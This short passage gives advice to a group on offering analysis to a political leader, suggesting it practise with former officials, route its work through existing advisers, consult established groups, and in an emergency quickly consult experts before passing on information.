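The group should usually start by practising with former officials. It can then offer its analysis to someone who already advises the leader and can reject or correct it. It should also ask established groups whether they are planning something similar, and commit in advance to dropping the idea if most of them think it harmful.

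Waiting could be the bigger mistake in an emergency. If a leader must decide tomorrow and the group has important information that nobody else has passed on, it should spend an hour consulting people who know the subject and the government. If most of them agree, it should pass the information to the adviser most likely to reach the leader in time.
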